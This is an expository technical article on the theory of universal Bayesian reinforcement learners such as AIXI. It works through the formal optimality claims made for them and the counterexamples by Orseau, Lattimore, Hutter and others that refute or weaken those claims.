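# Counterexamples to the optimality of universal and Bayesian reinforcement learners

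## Universal Bayesian agents and the optimality claimed for them

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Most of its theory assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the state in full, and that every mistake can be undone. General reinforcement learning drops those assumptions and requires little more than that a computer program could, in principle, generate the environment's responses. The best-known agent in this field is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with a prior probability for every computable environment, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

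AIXI, which no computer can run, is an idealization of what an agent would do with unlimited computation. It is still used as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), calls the framework "our current best understood formal asymptotic limit of machine intelligence". In AIXI's first decade, researchers claimed several optimality properties for it, most of them theorems and one a conjecture. Since 2010 theorists, Hutter among them, have built counterexamples that refute some of these claims and show that others are trivial. Each counterexample targets a precise statement, and those statements require some formal definitions.

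### Actions, percepts and value

At each time step t, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward r(t) between 0 and 1. The history h is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π maps each history to the next action, or to a probability for each action. An environment ν maps each history and action to a probability for each possible percept, and μ is the true environment. The next percept may depend on any part of the history. The agent and the environment interact only through actions and percepts. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the dualistic model and notes that it fits a chess program better than a robot, whose computer is itself part of the world.

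An infinite sum of rewards can diverge, so the agent multiplies the reward at step k by a discount γ(k), chosen so that all the discounts together have a finite sum. Let Γ(t) = γ(t) + γ(t+1) + … be the discount mass that remains at step t. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γ(t)) · E[ γ(t)r(t) + γ(t+1)r(t+1) + … ]

where the expectation runs over everything that π and ν may produce from h onwards. Division by Γ(t) keeps the value between 0 and 1. V⋆(ν, h) denotes the highest value that any policy attains there, and a policy is optimal for ν if it attains V⋆ after every history. Where h is missing from a formula, the history is empty.

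The effective horizon is the number of future steps that account for almost all of the discount mass. Under geometric discounting, γ(k) = γ^k, the horizon is constant. With γ = 1/2, seven steps account for 99% of the mass, and with γ = 0.99 it takes 459. Under a discount such as γ(k) = 1/k², the horizon grows with the agent's age and is roughly 99t steps at step t. The agent therefore becomes more patient as it ages, which some of the theorems below require.

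Which policy is optimal depends on the discount function, even without uncertainty. Consider an environment called Open with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.4 at every pull, and the right lever gives 0 at the first pull and 1 at every later one. With γ = 1/2, the normalized discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. Pulling left forever has value 0.4, and pulling right forever has value 0 · 1/2 + 1 · (1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 0.5, so right is optimal. An agent with γ = 1/4 puts three quarters of its weight on the next step, so pulling right forever has value 0.25 and left is optimal.

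### The universal mixture and AIXI

Normally the agent does not know μ. The Bayesian approach is to fix a countable class of candidate environments, give each a positive prior weight w(ν), and average them:

ξ = Σ w(ν) ν

This means that the probability ξ gives to a string of percepts e, if the agent takes the actions a, is the weighted average of the probabilities that the candidates give it. After a history with actions a and percepts e, Bayes' rule replaces each weight by

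w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(e | a) / ξ(e | a)

The weight w(ν | h) rises for environments that gave the actual percepts a high probability and drops to zero for those that ruled them out. Value is linear in the environment, so V(π, ξ, h) = Σ w(ν | h) V(π, ν, h). Most proofs in this area use this identity.

Suppose the agent with γ = 1/2 assigns prior weight 1/2 to Open and 1/2 to a second environment, Shut, where the left lever also gives a reward of 0.4 but the right lever always gives 0. The agent could test the right lever by pulling it twice and going back to the left one if the second pull gives 0. In Open this plan has value 0.5. In Shut it yields two zeros and then 0.4 on the remaining quarter of the discount mass, for a value of 0.1. Under the mixture the test has value 0.3, compared with 0.4 for pulling left forever, so the Bayes-optimal action is left.

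AIXI is the same kind of agent with a vastly larger class. Its candidates are all lower semicomputable environments, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below without knowing how close it has come. The weight of each is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on a fixed universal Turing machine (UTM), a machine that can run any program. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments dominate at the start. AIXI is then any policy that is optimal for ξ:

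AIXI(h) = an action a that maximizes V⋆(ξ, ha)

The expanded expression for V⋆ alternates between a maximum over the next action and an average over the next percept, up to the horizon. Finite sets of actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a summable discount guarantee that a maximizing policy exists, but it may not be unique because different actions can have equal value.

A candidate's probabilities may add up to less than one, which makes it a semimeasure. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, treat the missing probability as primarily a technical trick on which nothing depends, though it can be read as the chance that the world ends or the agent dies. The assumption that μ belongs to the class matters more, and it holds when μ is an ordinary computable world.

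### Why a predictor can use almost any universal machine

AIXI takes its prior from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's predictor sees a string of bits and assigns a probability to the next one. Its mixture M(x) is the probability that a universal machine, fed with fair coin flips as its program, prints something that begins with x. For every computable probability distribution ρ,

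M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)−c) · ρ(x)

with a constant c that does not depend on x or ρ. This property, dominance, carries all the error bounds.

The simplest bound assumes that the true sequence is deterministic and that the predictor always guesses the bit that is more likely under the mixture. When a guess is wrong, the mixture gave the actual bit probability at most 1/2, so the probability it assigns to the whole sequence so far falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability can never fall below about 2^(−K(μ)), so the predictor makes at most about K(μ) wrong guesses in total. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the same bound and describes it as tight in a certain sense.

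*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (Hutter, 2001) compares Solomonoff's predictor on random sequences with one that knows the true distribution μ. If the informed predictor makes E errors in expectation, Solomonoff's makes at most E + H + √(2EH), where H is at most K(μ) · ln 2 plus a constant. With E = 10,000 and H = 50, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 1,050 extra errors in expectation. The ratio of the two expected error counts tends to 1 as E grows.

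All this depends on the choice of UTM, because K does. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Any universal machine can run the programs of any other if it first reads an interpreter of some fixed length c, so for every object x

K′(x) ≤ K(x) + c

where K′ is complexity on the new machine. A change of machine therefore adds at most a constant to the error bound. The constant can be large, but the predictor pays it once, and as Leike remarks, Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible UTM.

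Leike and Hutter found that no invariance theorem for AIXI is possible. It was natural to hope for one, because AIXI uses the same prior and updating as Solomonoff induction, where the choice of UTM matters little. Genewein and colleagues report that people still often consider the choice irrelevant in the limit for this reason, but add that it may matter in practice.

### What changes when the predictor starts to act

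A predictor observes the correct answer whatever it guessed, just as a forecaster who wrongly predicts rain still sees that the day was dry. An agent observes only the percept that follows the action it took, not those that other actions would have produced.

In the two-lever example, the agent with equal weights on Open and Shut pulls left and receives a reward of 0.4. Both candidate environments gave this reward probability 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the weights at 1/2 each. The agent therefore faces the same calculation at every step and always pulls left. Its predictions of what it will see are perfect from the first step, but if the true environment is Open, the value of its policy stays at 0.4 when 0.5 was available.

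If the prior instead gives Open weight w, testing the right lever has value 0.1 + 0.4w, which exceeds 0.4 when w is above 3/4. At w = 0.8 the agent tests the right lever, discovers that it is better and stays with it. Moving from equal weights to w = 0.8 changes the odds between the two candidates from 1:1 to 4:1, which corresponds to two bits of program length in a prior of the form 2^(−K). A two-bit difference would lead a predictor to make about two more errors, but here it determines whether the agent loses reward at every step forever.

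This toy class has only two environments, so it does not show how AIXI behaves with infinitely many. AIXI does explore, even without a separate exploration rule, because information expected to increase later reward has value under ξ. But it is not guaranteed to explore enough.

### The claims

Short descriptions of AIXI tend to overstate its optimality. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) introduces it as part of a formalization of an agent "performing optimally across all computable environments". If that meant attaining the highest possible value in each environment, no agent could do it, because Open requires the right lever at the first step and Shut requires the left. Nor could any agent earn the maximal reward of 1 at every step in every environment, since many environments never give it. The actual claims for AIXI are weaker and vary considerably in strength.

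Pareto optimality is the mildest. No other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in one. That is, there is no π′ with

V(π′, ν) ≥ V(AIXI, ν) for all ν, and V(π′, ρ) > V(AIXI, ρ) for some ρ

Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), proved this from linearity. If such a π′ existed, its weighted average Σ w(ν)V(π′, ν) would exceed AIXI's, because every weight is positive. But that average is the value in ξ, which AIXI maximizes by definition. Hutter presented the property as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. It is not sufficient in the class of all computable environments, because every policy has it there.

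Balanced Pareto optimality is more demanding. It says that whatever a rival policy gains in some environments, it loses at least as much in others, after weighting:

Σ w(ν) · [V(AIXI, ν) − V(π′, ν)] ≥ 0 for every policy π′

If the rival does worse than AIXI only in environment λ, by an amount d, then its gain in another environment η is at most d · w(λ)/w(η). When η takes ten more bits to describe than λ, the ratio of the weights is 1,024, so a loss of 0.01 in λ allows a gain of up to about 10 in η. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the bound doesn't limit the gain in that case.

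The same property has a more famous name. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its average success over computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

By linearity, Υ(π) equals V(π, ξ), so AIXI has maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence, and a policy has maximal intelligence exactly when it is balanced Pareto optimal. Genewein and colleagues state AIXI's optimality in this form and specify that it concerns the average under the prior, not each individual environment. This claim is safe because it is close to a definition, but its value depends entirely on the prior weights w.

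The self-optimizing property makes contact with the true environment. Consider an agent with a lifespan of m steps and no discounting, and let Vₘ be the expected total reward over that lifespan. A policy is self-optimizing in a class if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class:

(1/m) · [Vₘ⋆(ν) − Vₘ(π, ν)] → 0 as m → ∞, for all ν

Hutter showed that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing whenever any policy is. Suppose π̃ is self-optimizing. The Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in ν, multiplied by w(ν), is at most its weighted shortfall over the whole class. The Bayes-optimal policy has the best weighted average value, so this weighted shortfall is at most that of π̃. Dividing by w(ν) bounds the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in ν by 1/w(ν) times the weighted shortfall of π̃, which, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

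The lever example agrees with the theorem. Over m steps, pulling left earns 0.4m. With equal weights, testing the right lever earns 0.7m − 0.9 on average, which is more when m exceeds 3. Whatever positive weight an agent gives to Open, it tests the right lever if its lifespan is long enough. The theorem covers ergodic Markov decision processes, worlds in which the next percept depends only on the current state and action and every state remains reachable. With discounting, it covers them if the effective horizon grows without bound. It does not cover AIXI in the full class of computable environments. Leike and Hutter point out that no policy is self-optimizing in that class, so the theorem's premise fails.

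On-policy convergence is the part of Solomonoff's result that does survive the step from predicting to acting. For any policy π and any environment μ in the class, the agent's estimate of the value of π becomes correct while it follows π:

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 with probability 1

The reason is again dominance. The mixture ξ gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability, so the two sets of predictions converge by a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Hutter's 2005 book gave a weaker version for Bayesian mixtures, with convergence in expectation, and Leike proved the one given here. The same policy π appears on both sides of the minus sign, so the formula doesn't show whether another policy would do better, and the agent that pulls left forever in Open satisfies it perfectly.

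To rule out that kind of failure one needs asymptotic optimality, which compares the agent with the best policy. Leike traces the notion to Hutter's 2005 book. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if, for every μ in it,

V⋆(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 with probability 1

along the histories that π itself produces. Weak asymptotic optimality asks only that the average of this gap over the first t steps goes to zero. If an agent has a gap of 0.3 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and none in between, it meets the weak condition and fails the strong one. The difference matters because exploration itself opens gaps, and an agent that never stops exploring keeps opening them.

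Other versions fall in between, such as convergence of the expected gap. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, relax the strong condition to require only that the gap eventually stay at or below a chosen ε. For a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, a probably approximately correct guarantee also specifies a step after which the gap stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Leike thinks that giving a concrete step of this kind is likely impossible for a class as large as AIXI's.

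AIXI was conjectured to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. If this were true, any universal prior would eventually be good enough for acting, as Solomonoff's theorem shows it is for predicting. Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010.

Asymptotic optimality has an odd feature. It compares the agent with the best policy from where the agent now stands. Suppose the agent has walked into a trap, a part of the environment that pays nothing and has no exit. From there the best attainable value is 0 and the agent's value is 0, so the gap is zero and the agent passes. Regret closes this loophole, because it counts from the first step. It is the expected total reward of the best policy over m steps minus the agent's own:

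R(m) = max over π′ of E[r(1) + … + r(m) under π′] − E[r(1) + … + r(m) under π]

The usual requirement is sublinear regret, meaning R(m)/m → 0. An agent that pulls left forever in Open has regret 0.6m − 1, which is linear. An agent that tests the right lever has no regret in Open and a regret of 0.8 in Shut, however long it runs. In general environments, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret, because any agent may enter a trap before it can learn about it.

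### What a counterexample can establish

Nearly all of these claims are about every environment in the class, every universal prior, or every rival policy. A single exception, even a contrived one, refutes such a claim. If a claim covers all computable environments, a computable environment that nobody would ever meet can still refute it.

Some counterexamples show that for every prior there is an environment in which the agent fails. These count against all Bayesian agents over the class, though each may fail in a different environment. Others show only that there is a prior with which the agent fails. These refute only the claim that any prior will do, and a defender can reply by asking for a better one. Leike and Hutter's bad priors give results of the second kind, and they say themselves that the UTMs behind these priors should count as unnatural.

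Neither kind of counterexample shows that failure is typical. Calling failure typical requires a probability distribution over environments, and the theory supplies only the prior w, under which AIXI has the best average performance by construction. Anyone who thinks the failures are common, or that they are rare, has to propose another distribution and defend it.

A construction can still be informative beyond its own case if it isolates the premise that a claim was missing. In Open, the agent with γ = 1/2 and equal prior weights never tries the lever that gives reward. With the same weights but an undiscounted lifetime of four steps, it tries that lever immediately.

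## A Bayesian agent that stops exploring too soon

Orseau's refutation of the conjecture about AIXI relies on the fact that a Bayes-optimal agent explores only while it expects exploring to increase its reward. In some computable environments, the agent stops expecting this before it has found the best policy. The theorem covers every prior over the computable environments, provided the agent fixes the prior in advance, so a better prior could only change the environments in which the agent fails. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which reviews AIXI while developing a theory of multi-agent learning, cites Orseau for the weaker claim that a badly chosen universal prior can keep AIXI from converging to optimal behavior.

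### An agent that gives up after three tries

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the mechanism with a small class of environments. The agent has two actions and observes only its reward. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some step i and 1 from step i onwards, and the agent does not know i. Its prior puts weight 1/2 on action 1 always giving 0, and weight 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) on each i = 0, 1, 2, … (1/4 for i = 0, 1/12 for i = 1, and so on). The discount is geometric with γ = 0.9, so the next step always carries a tenth of the remaining discount mass.

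Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 0, stays with it if it pays, and otherwise goes back to action 0 for good. With probability 1/4 the try succeeds and the value is 1. If it fails, the agent gets 0 for one step and 1/2 afterwards, for a value of 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45. The plan is therefore worth

0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.45 = 0.5875

against 0.5 for never trying, so a Bayes-optimal agent does explore early in its life.

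Now suppose that it takes action 1 at step 100 and receives 0. This rules out every i up to 100. The prior gave all later values of i a total weight of 1/204, so Bayes' rule raises the weight of "never" to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/204) = 102/103. Any plan that starts with another try is worth at most 0.45 if action 1 never pays, and at most 1 if it pays at some point. Under the posterior this gives at most

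(102/103) · 0.45 + (1/103) · 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The agent takes action 0 and receives 1/2. Every remaining hypothesis predicted that reward with certainty, so the posterior does not change, and the same calculation applies at the next step and at every step after it. If the truth is i = 150, the agent earns 1/2 forever where 1 was available.

Cohen and colleagues do not work out when the Bayes-optimal agent would try action 1, but dynamic programming gives the schedule. The agent first tries it at step 1, because waiting one step raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 1/3. If that fails, it tries again at step 7, and if that fails too, at step 106. The last wait is long because, after the failure at step 7, the chance that action 1 will ever yield reward is 1/10, barely above the 1/11 needed for a try to be worthwhile. The agent therefore waits until action 1, if it will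 ever yield reward, most likely already does. If the third try also fails, the agent never explores again. With i = 150, all three tries come too early.

A more patient agent explores for longer. With γ = 0.9, a failure at step 8 or later ends exploration, while with γ = 0.99 the failure must come at step 98 or later. A different prior also changes only when the agent stops, as long as "never" has positive weight. With each failure, the total weight on the other hypotheses shrinks towards zero, while the loss from a failed try stays at (1 − γ)/2.

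### Why the agent is right, and why more data does not help

The agent is right to stop, given its posterior. Suppose 103 agents have all just failed at step 100, in worlds that match that posterior. In 102 of the worlds action 1 never yields a reward, and in one it will. If every agent tries once more, the 102 lose 0.05 each in value, or 5.1 altogether, which is about ten times the most the remaining agent could gain (0.5).

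In the extended version of the theorem, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau accepts this reasoning and says that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense but that its behavior is "still the most rational one". Genewein and colleagues even present the behavior as an advantage over agents that get a bonus for novelty, since AIXI explores only where it expects to learn something useful and "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough. Asymptotic optimality requires success for i = 150 just as much as for "never", regardless of how certain the agent is. After its last try, the agent gives i = 150 a weight of only about 1 in 23,000.

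That weight then stays the same, because the agent cannot distinguish i = 150 from "never", however many rewards of 1/2 it gets from action 0. A single try at step 150 or later would distinguish them, because a reward of 1 rules out "never".

### Orseau's construction

The example depends on geometric discounting. If the effective horizon grows, the agent never gives up on action 1 for good. Under γ(k) = 1/(k(k+1)), for instance, the next step carries only 1/(t+1) of the remaining discount mass at step t. Trying action 1 therefore sacrifices a smaller share of the remaining discounted reward as t grows, while the probability that the action has already become rewarding can only rise as the agent waits. After a failure at step 100, another try becomes worthwhile soon after step 200, and the agent likewise tries again after every later failure.

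A counterexample that covers every discount function needs an environment where exploring sacrifices a lot of value however patient the agent becomes. Leike's proof of Orseau's theorem uses such an environment, μ. In its home state, action β gives a reward of 1/2 and the agent stays where it is. Action α, taken at step t, sends the agent through a corridor of zero-reward states before returning it home. The corridor is long enough that at most 1/t of the discount mass is left when the agent returns. With γ = 0.9, the corridor takes 44 steps if the agent enters at step 100 and 66 if it enters at step 1,000. With γ(k) = 1/(k(k+1)), it takes 9,900 steps if the agent enters at step 100. The best policy in μ always takes β and has value 1/2.

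Suppose that a Bayes-optimal agent with μ in its class entered the corridor infinitely often. Three facts then collide:

1. Whenever the agent enters at step t, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, which tends to zero.
2. By on-policy convergence, the agent's own estimate of that value approaches the true value. At the moments of entry the estimate must therefore tend to zero as well.
3. The environment μ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its posterior weight never falls below w(μ). Since β earns 1/2 in μ, the agent always has a plan that it values at w(μ)/2 or more.

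An agent that maximizes its estimated value cannot choose an action that it values at nearly zero when it has another worth w(μ)/2, so it enters the corridor only finitely often. The argument uses on-policy convergence, a guarantee that AIXI keeps. Once the agent can predict the results of its own exploration, it stops giving up reward to explore. Leike reports that Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

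Let t₀ be a step from which the agent in μ takes only β. Define ν as the environment that behaves like μ until t₀ and from then on gives reward 1 forever to an agent that takes α. Adding one number to the program for μ gives a program for ν, so ν is computable and has positive prior weight. The agent receives the same percepts in ν as in μ, so it also takes only β from t₀ onwards and has value 1/2, while the best policy has value 1.

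This gap is 1/2 at every step after t₀, so its average over time also tends to 1/2. The agent therefore fails even weak asymptotic optimality. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI has this property, according to Lattimore and Hutter (2011) in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. They also proved limits for policies that are not Bayesian and showed what extra exploration can achieve.

Neither environment contains a trap, because the corridor always leads back and the neglected action in ν is the best one. The risk of a fatal mistake can give an agent another reason not to explore, but Orseau's result does not depend on that risk.

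### How this differs from Bayesian inference going wrong

Statisticians already knew that Bayesian learning can fail in the limit. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published cases in which a posterior distribution settles on wrong answers even as independent data keep arriving. Lattimore and Hutter call Orseau's theorem "a bit reminiscent" of those results but say the details are very different.

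The failures that Diaconis and Freedman found need a prior over an infinite-dimensional family that gives the truth no positive weight of its own. AIXI's class of environments is countable and its prior gives the true environment positive weight, which is enough for its predictions to converge. Cohen and colleagues show why this still holds when the learner acts. An outside observer who knows the agent's policy and shares its prior over environments can watch the actions and percepts as one long sequence, and will have the same posterior as the agent at every step. The observer is an ordinary passive predictor, so the classical convergence theorem applies to both.

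The agent's inference is therefore sound, but its own policy determines what data it sees. Suppose an observer has the prior from the two-action example but sees at every step the reward action 1 would have given. By step 149 this observer gives "never" a weight of 151/152, more than the agent gave it after its failure at step 100. A single reward of 1 at step 150 then overturns this belief. Leike likewise points out that the Bayes-optimal policy does learn to act optimally on a history generated by a policy that explores enough.

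### The exception for ergodic Markov decision processes

The self-optimizing theorem shows that the Bayes-optimal agent explores enough without help in ergodic Markov decision processes, where every state stays reachable, if its effective horizon grows. Hutter states the horizon condition as γ(k+1)/γ(k) → 1 and shows that the value of the agent's policy then converges to the optimum if the agent's class contains only finite-state ergodic processes.

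The proof compares the agent with a policy the agent never follows. Starting at step k, this comparison policy takes random actions for Δ steps and estimates the transition probabilities from those steps alone. It then follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimate were correct. Because every state can be reached, random actions gather data on all of them, and the error of the estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√Δ. Because the horizon grows, Δ can also grow, but slowly enough that the random phase takes up a vanishing share of the discount mass. The comparison policy's value therefore approaches the optimum in every environment of the class.

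The rest goes as in the proof for average reward, with posterior weights in place of prior ones. If π is the Bayes-optimal policy and π̃ the comparison policy that starts from scratch after history h, then

V⋆(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) ≤ (1/w(μ | h)) · Σ w(ν | h) · [V⋆(ν, h) − V(π̃, ν, h)]

The sum tends to zero, and with probability 1 the weight w(μ | h) stays above some positive number, so the gap on the left also tends to zero.

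The argument requires the comparison policy to do well after the history h that the Bayes-optimal agent has produced. A policy that learns well only from data it has gathered itself does not meet this condition. Leike writes that the theorem has been "a source of great confusion" because Hutter's 2005 statement of it was not explicit about how the histories arise. In an ergodic process, the comparison policy can meet the condition by discarding h, because the agent's earlier actions have not made any state unreachable.

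Ergodicity is not sufficient without the growing horizon. Suppose a world has a single state, where action 0 gives a reward of 1/2 and action 1 gives either always 1 or always 0. An agent with γ = 0.9 that assigns "always 1" a weight of 0.05 values trying action 1 at 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.45 = 0.4775. This is less than the 1/2 it gets from action 0, so it never tries action 1, even though nothing in this world changes and no action has lasting consequences. Under γ(k) = 1/(k(k+1)), trying action 1 has the higher value from step 19 onwards.

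A growing horizon is not enough either. In Orseau's environment the agent can always get home, but the corridor lengthens with the horizon, so the reward lost by exploring never becomes negligible. The key assumption in the ergodic case is that the time needed to explore afresh, to any given accuracy, does not depend on when the agent starts, so a growing horizon eventually exceeds it.

The guarantee also depends on which environments the agent considers possible. Leike points out that it holds for an agent whose mixture contains only ergodic processes. AIXI's mixture also contains environments where a single wrong action leads to zero reward forever. AIXI may avoid exploring even a simple ergodic environment because of these other environments, and a prior that gives them enough weight can prevent exploration from the start.

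## Environments built to defeat any given policy

Orseau's theorem concerns Bayes-optimal agents, so it leaves open whether some other policy could be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter answered much of this question in 2011. They considered environments that are deterministic as well as computable, and proved three things:

1. If the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
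2. No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
3. With the discount γ(k) = 1/(k(k+1)), no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, whether it is computable or not.

The theorem covers only deterministic policies, because the paper defines a policy as allowing one action for each history. Some later summaries left out this restriction and reported that strong asymptotic optimality is impossible. An agent that makes some of its choices at random can achieve it, at least if its effective horizon is bounded.

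### A reward that unlocks after a long effort

The proof of the first result starts with an environment, μ, in which the agent has two actions, up and down. Up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0, so the best attainable value is 1/2.

Suppose that π is strongly asymptotically optimal. Its value in μ must then tend to 1/2. If π takes down throughout a stretch that carries more than a quarter of the remaining discount mass, its value at the start of the stretch is below 3/4 · 1/2 = 3/8. With γ = 0.9, three steps are enough, because they carry 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the mass. The value can fall below 3/8 only finitely often, so there is a step T after which π never takes down three times in a row.

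Now let ν be an environment that behaves like μ until T. From then on, if an agent takes down three times in a row, the third down and every later down give reward 1. The policy π never does this, so it receives the same rewards in ν as in μ and its value stays at or below 1/2. An agent that takes down at every step from some time after T receives 0, 0 and then 1 forever, for a value of 0.9² = 0.81. The gap is therefore at least 0.31 at every step after T. For other computable discount functions, the same construction with a suitable number of consecutive downs gives a gap of at least 1/4.

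A program for ν needs the rules of μ, the discount function and the number T. It doesn't need to contain π, which may be uncomputable, so the result covers AIXI and every other deterministic agent, however much it explores. To be strongly optimal in μ, an agent must stop making long attempts at down, and then it cannot find out that it is in ν.

### When rare exploration still costs too much

Weak optimality permits long attempts to explore if they become rare enough. Whether they can depends on how long each attempt must be, which depends on the discount function. With γ(k) = 1/(k(k+1)), the discount mass remaining at step t is 1/t, and half of it lies beyond step 2t. An agent at step t may have to explore for about t steps to find out about rewards that far ahead.

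The proof of the third result uses a milder μ, in which up gives 1/2 and down gives 1/4. Suppose that for infinitely many t, the policy takes down at every step from t to 2t. During the first half of such a stretch, more than a quarter of the remaining discount mass lies on the downs still to come, and each down earns 1/4 less than up would. The gap is therefore more than 1/16 at each step in that first half. Those steps make up a quarter of the first 2t steps, so the average gap over the first 2t steps is at least 1/64. Since this holds for infinitely many t, the average does not tend to zero and the policy is not weakly optimal.

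A weakly optimal policy must therefore stop making such attempts after some step T. In the matching environment ν, once an agent has taken down at every step from t to 2t for some t > T, every later down gives a reward of 1. Always taking down is then worth about 1/4 · 1/2 + 1 · 1/2 = 5/8, while π gets at most 1/2, so a gap of about 1/8 remains permanently.

Leike reports a more general result from Lattimore's 2013 thesis, that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal unless the effective horizon grows more slowly than t. A growing horizon helps in ergodic Markov decision processes but not here, because the environment can delay its rewards in proportion to the horizon.

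### An environment that runs the agent's program

The second result has the shortest proof. Let π be a computable policy with at least two available actions. Define an environment that runs π on the history so far and gives a reward of 0 if the agent takes the action π would take, and 1 otherwise. This environment is computable because π is. In it, π gets 0 at every step, while a policy that always chooses a different action from π gets 1. Lattimore and Hutter credit the idea to earlier work by Legg.

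They left open whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, remark that a simple modification of the proof also rules out strong optimality for computable randomized policies. One such modification rules out weak optimality too. The environment cannot predict the agent's random choice, but it can compute the probability of each action to within 0.01 and reward only the action with the lower estimate. With two actions, the agent takes that action with probability at most 0.51, so its value never exceeds 0.51. A policy that always takes the rewarded action has value 1, so the gap is at least 0.49 after every history.

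### The pattern behind the proofs

Lattimore and Hutter describe a common pattern in which one assumes that a policy is optimal in the required sense and picks an environment μ where this restricts what the policy can do. One then builds a second environment ν that is indistinguishable from μ along the policy's path but better somewhere off it. The environment that runs the agent's program is a limiting case, because it can compute the path exactly and place all the reward off it from the first step. Orseau's proof also has this form, but in it the agent stays on the path because it expects no gain from leaving.

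In each case, the environment ν depends on the policy. No single environment defeats every policy. If down unlocks its reward after step T, an agent that always chooses down is optimal from step T onwards. The theorem shows that every deterministic way of dividing time between exploring and exploiting is wrong in some environment, but it doesn't identify any task that is too hard to learn.

For randomized policies, the same argument gives a requirement instead of an impossibility, which Cohen and colleagues (2020) call the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose an agent completes some computable plan of m steps only five times from a recognizable situation that recurs forever. Some computable environment behaves like the true one until the sixth completion and then gives the maximal reward forever. An agent that never completes the plan a sixth time is not strongly optimal in that environment. A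 strongly optimal agent therefore carries out every such plan infinitely often with probability 1, including any that do irreversible harm. The lemma assumes that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, since an agent that already gets nearly the maximal reward has almost nothing to gain from exploring.

### How random choices escape the first result

The proof of the first result requires that long stretches of down lower the agent's value infinitely often. But value averages over the agent's future random choices, so a stretch that was unlikely in advance hardly lowers it.

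Suppose that at each step t the agent independently takes down with probability t^(−1/3), which is 0.1 at step 1,000 and 0.01 at step 1,000,000. In μ the gap is at most half the current probability, so it tends to zero, as strong optimality requires. The chance that the agent takes down three times in a row from step t is about 1/t. These chances sum to infinity, so with probability 1 such runs occur infinitely often, about seven times on average between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000. There is therefore no step T after which the runs stop, and the proof's construction of ν fails. The agent eventually finds the better reward whenever it becomes available.

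The agent must also be able to abandon an attempt partway through. If a single draw committed it to choosing down three times, its value after the first down would be 0.9² · 1/2 = 0.405 instead of 0.5, and this gap would recur with every attempt. If it draws again at each step, it will most likely choose up even after two downs, so its value stays close to 1/2.

Lattimore and Hutter write in their abstract that "no agent can satisfy the strong version" of asymptotic optimality, and Sunehag and Hutter (2012) repeat this for geometric discounting in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*. Both statements are correct only for deterministic agents. Whether a randomized agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal was still an open question in 2016. In 2019, Cohen, Catt and Hutter presented a randomized agent that achieves this under geometric discounting.

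Adding random actions at a decreasing rate is not enough in general. Cohen and colleagues point to environments whose important steps become ever rarer. Suppose the action "down" matters only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t. The chance that it explores at any of these steps after step 1,000 is less than 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + … = 1/512. If the exploration rate falls more slowly, the important steps can be rarer still. The agents that succeed in every computable environment therefore use what they have learned so far to decide when to explore.

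### Agents that never stop exploring

Lattimore and Hutter also give a positive result in the same paper. Their agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits the history. At each step t, it also has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. It spends roughly a hundred of its first million steps exploring.

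This is enough under geometric discounting. The agent only moves down its list and never moves past the true environment, so it eventually settles on one model. Suppose that acting on this model were worse than optimal by some fixed amount for a lasting share of the time. Infinitely many bursts would then begin at such moments. The horizon h is constant, so each sufficiently late burst has a fixed chance, about 1 in 2^h with two actions, of following the truly optimal policy for h steps. Eventually one burst does so, and the percepts contradict the model. The agent is therefore weakly optimal with probability 1. Lattimore and Hutter can also replace the coin flips with a fixed, sufficiently random sequence, which makes the policy deterministic but not computable.

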